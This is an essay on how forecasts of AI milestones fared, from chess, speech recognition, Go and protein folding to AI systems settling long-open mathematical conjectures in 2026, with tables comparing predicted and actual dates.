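Predictions of when a computer would play chess at world champion level varied widely. David Levy, an International Master, had won a 1968 bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. In 1986 he extended a graph of programs' ratings and got 1994. In 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players at a tournament in Edmonton gave estimates. The median was about 2000, and Levy's was 2014. *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, a newspaper column from February 1989, reports that Hans Berliner, a chess programmer at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted a machine would be stronger than Kasparov within three years.

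Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, answered 2000 in the survey, but by 1993 he had changed his answer to 2010–2020. He had spent two years working on pawns that no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can protect. Such a pawn may win the game or be lost, and programs couldn't search deeply enough to find out which. Hyatt could usually judge this himself, so he concluded that programs already searched well enough but needed better chess knowledge.

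| Forecast | Date given | The 1997 result was |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | By 1967 | 30 years late |
| Berliner, 1989 | By 1992 | 5 years late |
| Levy's graph, 1986 | 1994 | 3 years late |
| Median of the survey, 1989 | About 2000 | 3 years early |
| Levy's own answer, 1989 | 2014 | 17 years early |
| Hyatt, 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years early |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | After general intelligence | Before the step he thought necessary |

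The history of computer chess contains both a hidden obstacle and a shortcut. Simon and Newell underestimated how far rules of thumb would fall short on the computers of the time. Hofstadter included a step that turned out to be unnecessary. Whether computer chess was early or late depends on which forecast we compare it with.

Hofstadter had considered search and judged that it would fail. His law came from watching people expect that slightly deeper search would soon be enough to win, so search wasn't strictly an unknown unknown for him. In several of the famous AI cases, as in this one, a known method worked much better than expected.

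Whether the survey's median forecast was too early or too late also depends on which milestone is used. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. Levy (1997) placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, without ranking it first. According to the Swedish Chess Computer Association's records, the best machine rating did not pass the best human rating until 2006. Measured against that date, the median was six years too early instead of three years too late.

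Simon cared less about the date. In Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an exchange of emails, he called the 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That is fair as a judgment on whether computers could do these things at all, which many people doubted, but not on the claim that they would do them "within ten years".

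Levy's graph gave a better forecast than most of the people in the table, including Levy. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the best programs' ratings between 1984 and 2018 that exceeded ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Deep Blue arrived roughly when someone extrapolating the ratings would have expected, although it removed the largest step for someone forecasting from a list of required steps.

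### Speech and translation

In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, argued that speech recognition would remain very limited unless machines understood speech nearly as well as native speakers do. Many phrases sound alike, and listeners use the meaning to choose between them. Like Hofstadter, Pierce gave no date but thought a very demanding step had to come first.

In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defense research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Sutton (2019) recalls in *The Bitter Lesson* that many entrants used human knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, while others used statistical methods that did much more computation, and that the statistical methods won. These methods used *hidden Markov models*, which treat speech as a chain of sounds that the computer can't observe directly. Each sound has some probability of producing a given acoustic signal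 and some probability of being followed by any other sound, and the computer estimates these probabilities from recordings.

To transcribe a recording, the computer looks for the words that maximize

P(recording | words) × P(words).

The first factor measures how well the words fit the signal, and the second measures how common they are. Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" one and a half times as well as "recognize speech", but people say "recognize speech" fifty times as often. "Recognize speech" is then about 33 times as likely, so a program can choose it using a table of frequencies, without the understanding that Pierce thought the job would take.

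DARPA wanted a system within five years that could handle connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy met this target on time, in 1976. Microsoft matched professional transcribers on ordinary telephone conversations forty years later, in 2016, using neural networks. Those networks didn't understand conversation as a native speaker does, so this result also came before the step the sceptic had listed.

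Early researchers made both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts about machine translation. In 1954 an IBM computer translated about sixty Russian sentences, and Léon Dostert of Georgetown University suggested that machine translation might be a reality in important fields within three to five years. In a 1960 paper, Bar-Hillel called fully automatic high-quality translation unattainable and gave the example "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know that a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen to see that "pen" here means a child's playpen. Bar-Hillel thought nobody could give a machine all the knowledge of this kind it would need.

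Google replaced much of its statistical translation with neural networks in 2016, about sixty years after Dostert expected machine translation to work. Bar-Hillel thought fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, because a program would need to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens to translate "The box was in the pen." Language models now usually choose the right meaning of "pen." Bar-Hillel was right that good translation needs knowledge of the world, but developers didn't have to write that knowledge down, because a network trained on enough text learns a good deal of it.

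### Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering 250^4, or nearly 4 billion, lines of play. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position, which gives 35^4, or 1.5 million. Programmers also had no simple way to score a Go position, because the stones are identical and the value of each depends on the stones around it. After Deep Blue's victory, some researchers moved to Go because brute force seemed unlikely to work on it.

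In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, predicted that the same brute-force approach would produce a Go program of world-champion strength within ten years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that it would take perhaps another ten years.

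DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. It used two kinds of neural network to narrow its search. One had learned from human games which moves a strong player was likely to consider, so the program could skip most of the roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position. The other estimated who was winning, and had learned this from games the program played against itself.

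The result came about eight years earlier than Coulom's guess and eighty years earlier than Hut's. Hsu's deadline was right, but he expected the wrong method. Forecasts that assume a single method are therefore hard to grade, because the date can be right even when the method is wrong.

AlphaGo was less surprising when measured against the trend in Go programs. In a 2021 discussion with Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. (One stone is the advantage a weaker player gets from starting with an extra stone on the board.) The first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and about one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. Christiano concluded that AlphaGo was only slightly ahead of the trend.

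AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, learned without any human games. DeepMind rated it about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier pace of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted some years because hardware had improved and because games between versions of one program exaggerate their differences. His best guess was that it was about ten years ahead.

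Yudkowsky objected that people can search the past for a measure that makes any event look predictable. He considered going from a good amateur to the best professionals in four years an enormous leap. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That answers the hindsight objection for the rate of progress, but to predict the date, a forecaster in 2014 still needed to know how many stones separated strong amateurs from Lee Sedol. An error of three stones would have moved the predicted date by three years.

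### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists could measure a shape in the laboratory, but this might take months or years, so they wanted to predict it from the order of the amino acids.

In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, the protein has about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes, and testing ten trillion a second would take about 10^27 years. Real proteins often fold in less than a second. Many scientists therefore expected that they would have to understand or simulate the physical process. In 1999 IBM announced that it would spend $100 million over five years on a computer, Blue Gene, that could simulate proteins folding.

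Every two years since 1994, researchers have tested methods for predicting protein structures in a competition called CASP, which uses structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100, and about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, the best teams scored about 40 in 2016, not much better than ten years before. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 on the hardest proteins in 2018. Its successor scored 87 on them in 2020, and its median score across all the proteins was 92.4.

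AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. It starts by finding versions of the protein in many other species. If two amino acids tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because when one gets larger, the other has to get smaller to fit. The second version combined such clues in a neural network trained on about 170,000 known structures. Other groups had used these paired changes for years, so the novelty was how much a network could infer from them.

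There are few dated forecasts to compare this with. Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted, but he said so after the event.

A trend forecast would have been of little help until the data included the new method's results. Someone who extended the scores for hard proteins up to 2016 would have had a nearly flat line and no useful date. Extending the gain from 2016 to 2018 would have given scores of 80 in 2020 and 90 in 2021, which is close to what happened. Chess was different because one method improved steadily for decades.

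### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward), drew a general lesson from cases like these. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. A breakthrough eventually comes from a competing approach that relies on search or learning and improves with more computation. He called the lesson bitter because the success comes at the expense of the approach researchers preferred. Besides games and speech, his examples include computer vision, where neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes.

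Sutton's explanation is that researchers treat computing power as fixed, which is nearly true during one project but badly wrong over a career. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 2.8-fold during a three-year project and about 1,000-fold in twenty years. A forecast of the research steps needed over the next twenty years will usually include work that makes sense only with today's computers.

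If Sutton is right, forecasters should expect general methods to remove steps even when they can't name the method. But his lesson doesn't help them predict when this will happen. Sutton says the breakthrough arrives "eventually", and notes that Go followed the pattern of chess twenty years later. Someone who fully accepted the lesson in 1957 could still have been thirty years wrong about when a computer would become chess champion.

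Rodney Brooks, a roboticist known for his work at MIT, replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human design had moved elsewhere. People chose the structure of image-labeling networks so that an object counts as the same object wherever it appears in the picture. People also create the training data and labels, pick the architecture for each problem, and design special chips to run the result. He thought that counting only the human knowledge that disappeared gives a misleading idea of the total effort.

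The four cases give Brooks a good deal of support. Deep Blue ran on specialized chips that each searched 2 to 2.5 million chess positions a second, according to Hsu's *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999). Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002) also credit a complex formula for scoring positions and a database of grandmaster games. AlphaFold's designers built in the geometric rule that the distances between any three amino acids must form a possible triangle. Biologists had taken about fifty years to collect its training data, and no amount of computing power in 1990 would have replaced the structures they hadn't yet measured.

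AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence for Sutton's argument, because it became stronger than its predecessors after DeepMind removed human games from the training. People still supplied the rules and designed the network. For a forecaster, Sutton's and Brooks's essays are compatible. Sutton gives a reason to cross steps off the list, while Brooks shows why others, such as collecting the data, should be added. The added steps may take longer than the ones they replace.

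Brooks also expected the approach to run into limits, because chips were improving more slowly and training was becoming too expensive for universities. Training costs have grown far beyond a university's budget, but companies have paid them, and AI has continued to improve with larger models.

Later discussion has focused more on where the lesson applies. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) considers companies that want to train AI agents on the results they want, without first describing how their employees work. This requires a concrete definition of a good result that an agent can't satisfy by cheating, and data on how the company produces such results, but many organizations have neither.

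The same essay argues that adding computing power is often impractical, and uses the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample to the lesson. Stockfish runs on an ordinary laptop and is far stronger than Deep Blue, so efficient programming matters. But it is an odd counterexample, because Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 and by 2024 had removed the last of their handwritten rules for scoring positions. EconLog's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) describes scaling as training larger models on more data with more computing power, and including data brings the lesson a little closer to Brooks's view.

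### Problems chosen before the outcome

Chess, speech, Go and protein structure are famous because general methods worked on them, so they have the same bias as Hirschman's development projects.

Simon and Newell made the four predictions in their speech before anyone knew the outcomes, so nobody could have selected them for how they turned out. Besides a computer chess champion, they predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. None of these had clearly happened by 1967. The theorem took decades longer, and psychologists still don't usually write their theories as programs. General methods eventually helped with at least two of the four, but never ahead of the predicted date.

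In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. The typical answer for matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, was around 2050, but AI systems did it in 2025, about 25 years earlier than predicted. For folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, the typical answer was about 2022, which was too early, since no robot could do it by then.

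Researchers have found no such shortcut to some other goals. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. In 2022 DeepMind used a general method, training a neural network to control the plasma in an experimental reactor, but no fusion plant sells electricity yet. There is also no approved HIV vaccine.

Earthquake prediction is a closer comparison, because it also involves finding patterns in data. In 1976 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences thought reliable predictions might become routine within ten years in areas with enough instruments. Seismologists have since trained neural networks on huge collections of recordings. These networks detect many small earthquakes that people used to miss, but nobody can reliably predict the date of a large one.

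One reason is the supply of examples. In three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself and learned the winner of each one immediately. The world has about 15 earthquakes a year of magnitude 7 or more, so collecting as many examples would take more than 300,000 years. Fusion and vaccine research have a similar difficulty, because each serious test requires a reactor or a trial. The four successes all had plentiful examples or a fast simulator, and a score that a computer could calculate. When a problem has these features, a forecaster should therefore give much more weight to the possibility that a general method will solve it, and can usually check for them in advance.

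### Passing the test without the ability

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess, but not about intelligence. During the 1996 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov, he told reporters, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." The Spokesman-Review quotes him as adding that a computer can play chess without deep thinking, just as a plane flies without flapping its wings. If so, the computer passed the test that people had set for intelligence without being intelligent.

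Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made the same distinction after that match in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. He wrote that events had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's speculation about chess programs. Yet Deep Blue couldn't determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever be on a white one. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak, and Davis thought this showed that Hofstadter was right about the value of abstraction. Deep Blue won the rematch a year later, still without the ability to step back from the game.

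Passing a test is stronger evidence of an ability when a machine without that ability would be less likely to pass. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a computer will have general intelligence by some date, and is sure that such a computer would win at chess. Let *q* be the chance that a computer without general intelligence would win. If the computer wins, the chance that it has general intelligence is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9*q*).

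| Chance of winning without the ability (*q*) | Chance of the ability after a win |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

Hofstadter's speculation amounted to a *q* of almost zero. Once he accepted that plain search could win, the victory was hardly any evidence of general intelligence. Forecasters who use a test as a milestone toward a larger goal should therefore expect shortcuts to bring the milestone earlier without necessarily bringing the goal closer.

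The objection is weaker when the test is whether people got what they wanted. A biologist who needs a protein's shape can use AlphaFold's prediction even though it doesn't explain how the chain folds. Someone studying the folding process, or a protein that switches between several shapes, gets much less from it. Whether the shortcut counts as an early solution depends on which of these needs the forecast was about.

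A harder version of a test can also rule out a shortcut that worked on the easier one. Word frequencies were enough for a rough translation, but translating Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly, and for the right reason, takes some knowledge of boxes and pens. Today's language models can also answer Davis's question about the bishop. They came a quarter of a century after Deep Blue, and their developers built them by training networks on text, a method that owed very little to the search that beat Kasparov.

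## Long-open mathematical problems settled in 2026

Forecasts about mathematical conjectures are easier to grade than forecasts about translation or common sense, because nobody can change what counts as a proof. In 2026, AI systems settled hundreds of open problems, including one from 1859. Forecasters had predicted when some of them would be settled.

### How long conjectures used to last

Bergal estimated this for the research group AI Impacts in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. The group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, noted when mathematicians had posed and resolved each one, and updated the list in 2020. Many were still open, and leaving those out would have made conjectures look much easier to resolve than they are.

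The *Kaplan–Meier estimator* can account for conjectures that are still open. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose mathematicians solved one conjecture after 20 years and another after 80, while a third is still open after 50 years and a fourth after 150. At year 20, one of the four was solved, so 3/4 remained open. Only the second and fourth count at year 80, because the first was already solved and the third has been open for only 50 years. One of those two was solved at year 80, so the estimated share that lasts more than 80 years is 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%. Counting only the solved conjectures would have given zero.

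Bergal's curve closely matched an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, as if each open conjecture had a constant chance of about 0.6% a year of being settled. If the chance is constant, a conjecture open for 150 years has the same median remaining wait as a new one.

The list contains only conjectures that people remember, which could distort the estimated half-life in either direction. The estimate is too short if people forget old conjectures that nobody solved, and too long for a typical conjecture if they remember the ones on the list because they were unusually hard.

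The Millennium Prize Problems provide a rough check. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven unsolved problems. With a half-life of 117 years, we would expect mathematicians to solve 7 × (1 − 2^(−25/117)), or about one, in the next 25 years. They solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

### What forecasters expected

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed a panel of 339 experts on AI in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. At the historical rate, the chance that anyone would solve at least one of the six remaining problems in 15 years was about 41%.

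The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 20.4%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The panel's superforecasters, who had very accurate records in earlier contests, gave 20.5%. A problem counted as solved only when the Clay institute accepted the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication, so a solution had to appear by about the end of 2028. At the historical rate, the chance of anyone producing one by then was roughly 10%, about half the chance the experts gave AI.

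One of the superforecasters, Dan Mayland, gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He relied partly on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland also thought that something very hard for people might be fairly easy for a machine, and that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

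Users of the forecasting website Metaculus became more pessimistic during this period about when an AI working alone would solve a Millennium problem and have the solution published in a peer-reviewed journal (*When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*, 2024). Their median answer was December 2033 in January 2025 and December 2035 by June 2026. The chance they gave to a date before 2030 fell from 39% to 26.5%. If they had assumed a constant chance each year, 17 months without a solution would have moved the median date 17 months later, but it moved 24 months. OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems about three months after the June 2026 forecast.

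Several dated forecasts exist for the Riemann hypothesis. Two appeared on Metaculus pages for related questions: *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* by casens (2021) and *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* by isinlor (2020).

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date | How much earlier the proof came |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Metaculus, 65 people | April 2044 | 17 years |
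| November 2025 | Metaculus, 21 people | December 2059 | 33 years |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | 2040s | At least 13 years |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | 2050 | About 23 years |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | 2035 | 8 or 9 years |

The last estimate became well known after the proof, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a week earlier forecasters had still expected it in 2035. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, traces the estimate to a Metaculus question about when someone would resolve the hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026.

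These medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. In July 2025 they put the chance of a date before June 2030 at about one in four. A proof in 2026 was far earlier than their median, but they hadn't ruled it out.

### The results

The table lists the best-known problems that AI settled in 2026, with the date when the result became public.

| Date | Problem | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
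| May 20 | Unit distance | How many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart? | More than Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 |
| By July | Jacobian conjecture | If a polynomial map is reversible near every point, is it reversible everywhere? | Not always, in three or more dimensions |
| September 8 | Navier–Stokes | Can a smooth fluid flow develop a singularity in finite time? | Yes |
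| October 6 | OpenAI's release | 372 problems from most areas of mathematics | Full solutions to 63%, special cases of another 27% |
| October 26 | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Does the logic problem 3-SAT take exponentially long to solve? | No |
| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis | Do the zeros that govern the spacing of the primes all lie on one line? | Yes |
| December 2 | Invariant subspace problem | Does every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable Hilbert space map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself? | No |

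Most mathematicians had believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how an OpenAI model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within weeks, people substantially improved the result.

The Navier–Stokes problem had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems for almost a year, with help from AI, and had a breakthrough on August 15. On September 1, according to OpenAI's account as quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumors that somebody had solved two Millennium problems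 and set its newest model to work on all the open ones. The model solved Navier–Stokes after about 88 hours. The effort used up to 10,000 AI agents at once, and the researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no fast algorithm can improve even slightly on the best known approximations unless P = NP. It also included a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2. These zeros were already known to have real parts between 0 and 1, and the new proof excluded any beyond 7/8 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). This limits the error in the predicted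 number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10^16, those limits are about 10^14 and 10^8.

Six weeks later Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the full hypothesis.

### Short answers and very long ones

Some of these answers are easy to check. To verify a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematician calculates one determinant and confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this check is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the example. The paper that settled the invariant subspace problem is five pages long, according to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026).

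Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Häggström says the AI's written explanation runs to more than 250,000 pages, which would take someone reading 50 pages a day about 14 years.

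Even so, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. For the Poincaré conjecture, seven years passed between publication and the Clay institute's announcement that the proof had met its conditions. Forecasters who allowed years for experts to check a long proof were allowing for work that Lean can now do in a day. Automated checking is a shortcut in the same sense as the speech model that made the dictionary unnecessary.

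The length of a first proof is also a poor measure of a problem's difficulty. Michael Rubinstein recorded in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared five days after the original. The later version is more than 200 times shorter.

Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in the October release, or 21%. Most of the others were general proofs. Counterexamples that people had overlooked are therefore a minority of AI's results in the release, though several of the famous results are of this type.

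### Easier problems or stronger solvers

A problem may be solved earlier than expected because it was easier than people thought, because solvers had become stronger, or because somebody finally made a serious effort. If the problem was just easier, we learn little about others, but stronger solvers should settle many other problems sooner too.

Some of the problems look easier in hindsight. Researchers found simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). People can miss an answer for decades partly because they expect the opposite one. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) gives an example from the October release. In 2007, he and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its data if it had the right source of classical information to consult. The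 answer was yes, which most experts hadn't expected.

There is also a selection effect, since a model that tries 4,000 problems will tend to solve the ones whose difficulty people had overestimated. Yudkowsky thought this reasonably explained the earlier results, but not the Riemann hypothesis, because people had for decades named solving it as a warning sign of very capable AI. OpenAI's agents had also tried it in September and failed, and it was no easier in November.

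Effort is harder to rule out. Before the proof, Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* described how few mathematicians were working on the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose 20 people work seriously on a conjecture and the median time to settle it is 117 years. If 10,000 equally good, fully independent solvers replaced them, the median would fall by a factor of 500, to about three months. The gain would be smaller with copies of one AI model, because they share the same blind spots.

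This could partly explain the Navier–Stokes result, which used thousands of agents and cost millions of dollars, but it doesn't explain the October release. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result in that release took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product anyone can buy. A stronger solver is the best explanation for how hundreds of problems were solved with so little computing power each.

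Language models were probably an unknown unknown to someone who estimated in 1990 when mathematicians would prove the Riemann hypothesis. The experts surveyed in 2025 had thought of them, because they were asked about AI, and were wrong only about how quickly AI would improve.

The Riemann proof also differs from what happened in chess, where search made general intelligence unnecessary. In March 2026 Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving them almost certainly requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Alpöge's letter about the proof describes combining two quite different ideas, so the AI doesn't seem to have skipped that step, though it finished it much faster than people expected.

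### Why the dates moved together

Suppose there are ten open problems, each with a 5% chance of being solved this year. If each depends on a separate insight, the chances are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that a new solver will appear this year. If it does, it has a 50% chance of solving each problem. Otherwise, nobody solves any of them. Each problem still has a 5% chance, but if one is solved, several others probably will be too.

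| | Separate causes | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number solved | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that none is solved | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that five or more are solved | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 16 |
| Chance for a second problem once one is solved | 5% | 50% |

If the problems were independent and solved at the historical rate, the chance of settling at least two of the six remaining Millennium problems in one year would be about 1 in 2,000. If the solutions had a common cause, most years would pass without any results and then many would arrive at once, which is much closer to what happened in 2026.

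The last row of the table is the most useful for a forecaster, because it implies that one result should change the forecast dates of the others. Something like this happened in the prediction markets for P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the market's probability of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. He thought this was an overreaction, but that 5% had been too low.

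There is direct evidence that the results in the October release had a common cause. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that one OpenAI model produced them, mostly from a single prompt to a single agent. Some results also led to others. Mathematicians used techniques related to the unit distance counterexample to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, and Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof begins with an idea that OpenAI announced on October 6.

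Hidden obstacles usually don't spread like this. The second set of vowels delayed one transcription project but didn't affect any other team's schedule. A gap in one proof doesn't create a gap in an unrelated one. If a funder supports a hundred projects with separate obstacles, only some will be late, but a general solver can help all hundred finish sooner.

Obstacles can also share a cause. A war, a funding cut or a ban on training larger AI models could delay many results at once. Results that build on each other can also fail together. Leech and colleagues point out that the October proof on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which concerns equations with fractional solutions, depends on two other new results from the same release.

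The 372 problems were settled faster than expected for a common reason, which also limits how much we can learn from 2026 about shortcuts in general. For estimating how often general methods produce results sooner, they are closer to one case than to 372 separate ones.

It is also unclear how far this cause extends. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, argued that the system might be a step toward general intelligence or might work only where a computer can verify the answers, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell. As in chess and Go, a program can grade an attempted proof without waiting for an experiment, so a forecaster should revise the expected date for settling another conjecture much more than the expected date of an HIV vaccine.

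### How many problems AI failed to solve

News reports concentrate on solved problems, but several teams also published how many they tried.

| Attempt in 2026 | Problems tried | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, Millennium problems, September | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

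The two DeepMind attempts used problems posed by Erdős, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, had collected on a website, but the second attempt used only those that people had already written in formal logic. The October attempt used different problems, so the table doesn't measure how fast AI improved. Every attempt failed on most of its problems. The October figure includes partial results, and counting only full solutions, the model solved about 234 problems, or 6%.

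A success can also turn out to be an old result. In January, DeepMind's team solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine others that the website had listed as open. At Christmas 2025, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that an AI had solved another of the problems, but Erdős had published a solution in 1977.

In August 2026, Quanta Magazine counted 652 open problems and 565 solved ones on Bloom's site. P versus NP was still open in early December. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026), Dan Kagan-Kans reported that OpenAI had proved half of another Millennium problem by showing that the Yang–Mills theory of the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined, but that the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

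These failures are compatible with a common cause, since a stronger solver can still fail, as it did on five of the ten problems in the example. But the failures are a reason not to assume that any particular conjecture will be solved soon. Judging only from the October release, someone might have given a similar problem roughly a 9% chance of being solved by that model in one attempt.

### Solving and understanding

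On September 11, 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

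Mathematicians have usually treated proving a result and understanding the proof as nearly the same, because a person who found a proof had to understand it and could explain it to others. But the day after the October results were released, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs were yet understood by anyone. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help and described its main construction as "alien craziness", but thought people could learn a lot from it.

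Checking can take a lot of work too when there is no formal proof. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that this was a main finding of First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics. Its organizers found that it took considerable human attention to tell whether the AI's solutions were right.

Despite these concerns, Aaronson called it "totally untenable" to say that companies shouldn't use AI to solve open problems. He argued that anyone is free to try them and that the new ideas could eventually prove useful. But in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the proof's ideas for themselves, which he expected to take years.

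AI might also shorten that work by simplifying proofs and answering questions about them. For now, the date depends on which goal the forecaster meant. Someone who predicted in 2020 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would exist by 2100 was too pessimistic by more than seventy years. We can't yet judge a prediction that mathematicians would be able to explain one to their students by 2030.

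## Whether scale makes arrival times more predictable than insight

The forecasts in earlier sections give very different odds of a long wait. Erdil gave a 20% chance that automating remote jobs would take more than 175 years, mainly because he doubted that more computing power would be enough. Kokotajlo trusted the trends and gave a 90% chance that AI would fully automate coding within four years. Both forecasts fit the common belief that research goals are reached on a fairly predictable date if they need only more resources, but may take years or centuries if they need an insight.

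A short calculation shows when this belief is right. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real problem.

### Waiting for an idea

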